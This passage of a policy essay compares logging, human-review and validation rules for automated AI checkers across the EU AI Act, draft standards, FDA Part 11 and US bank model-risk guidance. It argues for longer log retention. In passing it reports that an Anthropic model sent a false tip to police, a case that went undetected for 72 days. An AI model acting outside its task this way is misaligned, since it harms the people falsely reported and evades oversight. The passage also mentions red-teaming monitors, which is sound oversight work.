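The co-founder also wants organisations to keep such logs for longer, citing three delays. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm one. Logs that expired after 30 days would have been useless in all three cases. Mitiga has a commercial interest in more monitoring, but the delays support keeping logs for longer.

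More detailed US guidance is still to come. NIST (2026) found repeated calls for guidance on monitoring AI systems after deployment. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency plans to examine how logging should change for AI, which could lead it to update its general guide to managing logs.

### Older rules for drug companies and banks

Some industries have had stricter rules for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration's rules on electronic records, known as Part 11, date from 1997. They require secure, computer-generated audit trails that log the time of every entry that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure what the record contained before, and a company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time of signing and what the signature means, such as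 review or approval.

The AI Act's logging rule has none of these details. Under a rule like Part 11, the insurer would have to keep the trail for a refusal as long as it keeps the refusal letter, and a handler's signature would have to show whether they had reviewed the letter or only released it. But Part 11 was written for human operators, so it doesn't address an AI checker's verdicts. In 2003 the FDA also announced that it would use discretion in enforcing some of Part 11's requirements, including those on audit trails.

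Bank supervision offers a better precedent for calibration. The Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on model risk in 2011. It called for people who neither built nor used a model to validate it, with enough expertise and influence to challenge it. They were supposed to compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes, keep monitoring it and review it periodically, even if a vendor had supplied it. (Supervisors revise such guidance, so a bank should check which version is in force and whether it covers generative AI.)

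Under the 2011 approach, the insurer would treat the checker as a model in its own right, and someone outside the checking lead's team would have to test the checker's verdicts against settled cases. The AI Act requires less independence. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body, so the provider of a life insurance system would assess its own product.

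### Should governments wait?

The EU delayed its AI rules because standards and national authorities were late, and because companies would have had to spend more than expected to comply while the rules' details were still missing.

Another reason not to prescribe methods for automated checks is that the methods are still changing. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposed the Rogan–Gladen correction for AI judges in late 2025, and Chen and colleagues soon showed that prediction-powered inference is more precise when the labels come from a random sample. A law that had prescribed the earlier method would already be out of date. Requiring a fixed number of labels would also burden small firms, which need about as many as large ones, and requiring a person to approve every output could produce more signatures without more careful reading.

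On the other hand, an organisation can't recreate a log that nobody kept, though it can redo a poor calibration. Companies also have a motive to keep fewer records, since these may be used against them in court. Waiting would have a lasting effect in the EU, because systems that launch before the duties start may stay exempt for years.

The case for waiting is therefore convincing for calibration methods but weak for basic records. Drug companies have been subject to audit trail rules since 1997, and the insurer's check entries would take only 200 megabytes a month. Legislators could require organisations to log every verdict in high-stakes decisions, including passes, and to keep the log for as long as someone can dispute the decision. They could also require organisations to report a checker's miss rate with a margin of error, and leave the choice of method open until the standards are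 ready.

### What each instrument requires

| Instrument | Logging | Human review | Checker validation | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Automatic logs of events relevant to risk and monitoring | Competent people who can override and stop the system | No separate requirement; accuracy rules for the system as a whole | At least six months; financial institutions follow financial services law |
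| ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229 (voluntary, not final at their latest known stage) | Detailed requirements in draft | Separate draft on human oversight | Not settled | Draft ISO/IEC rules: long-term storage only for legal or regulatory needs |
| US practices of October 2026 (voluntary) | Confirm that logging works before restarting agents | Outside auditors; senior leaders accept the risk before a start or restart | People and AI systems try to defeat the monitors | Preserve evidence as far as an investigation needs it |
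| US drug rules, Part 11 (binding, with some enforcement discretion) | Secure, time-stamped trail that preserves earlier entries | Signatures that show name, time and meaning | Validation of computer systems, with no specific rule for AI checkers | At least as long as the record itself |
| US bank guidance on model risk (2011 version) | Documentation of models and their validation | Independent experts who can challenge the model | Yes, if the checker counts as a model; includes comparison with outcomes | No fixed period |
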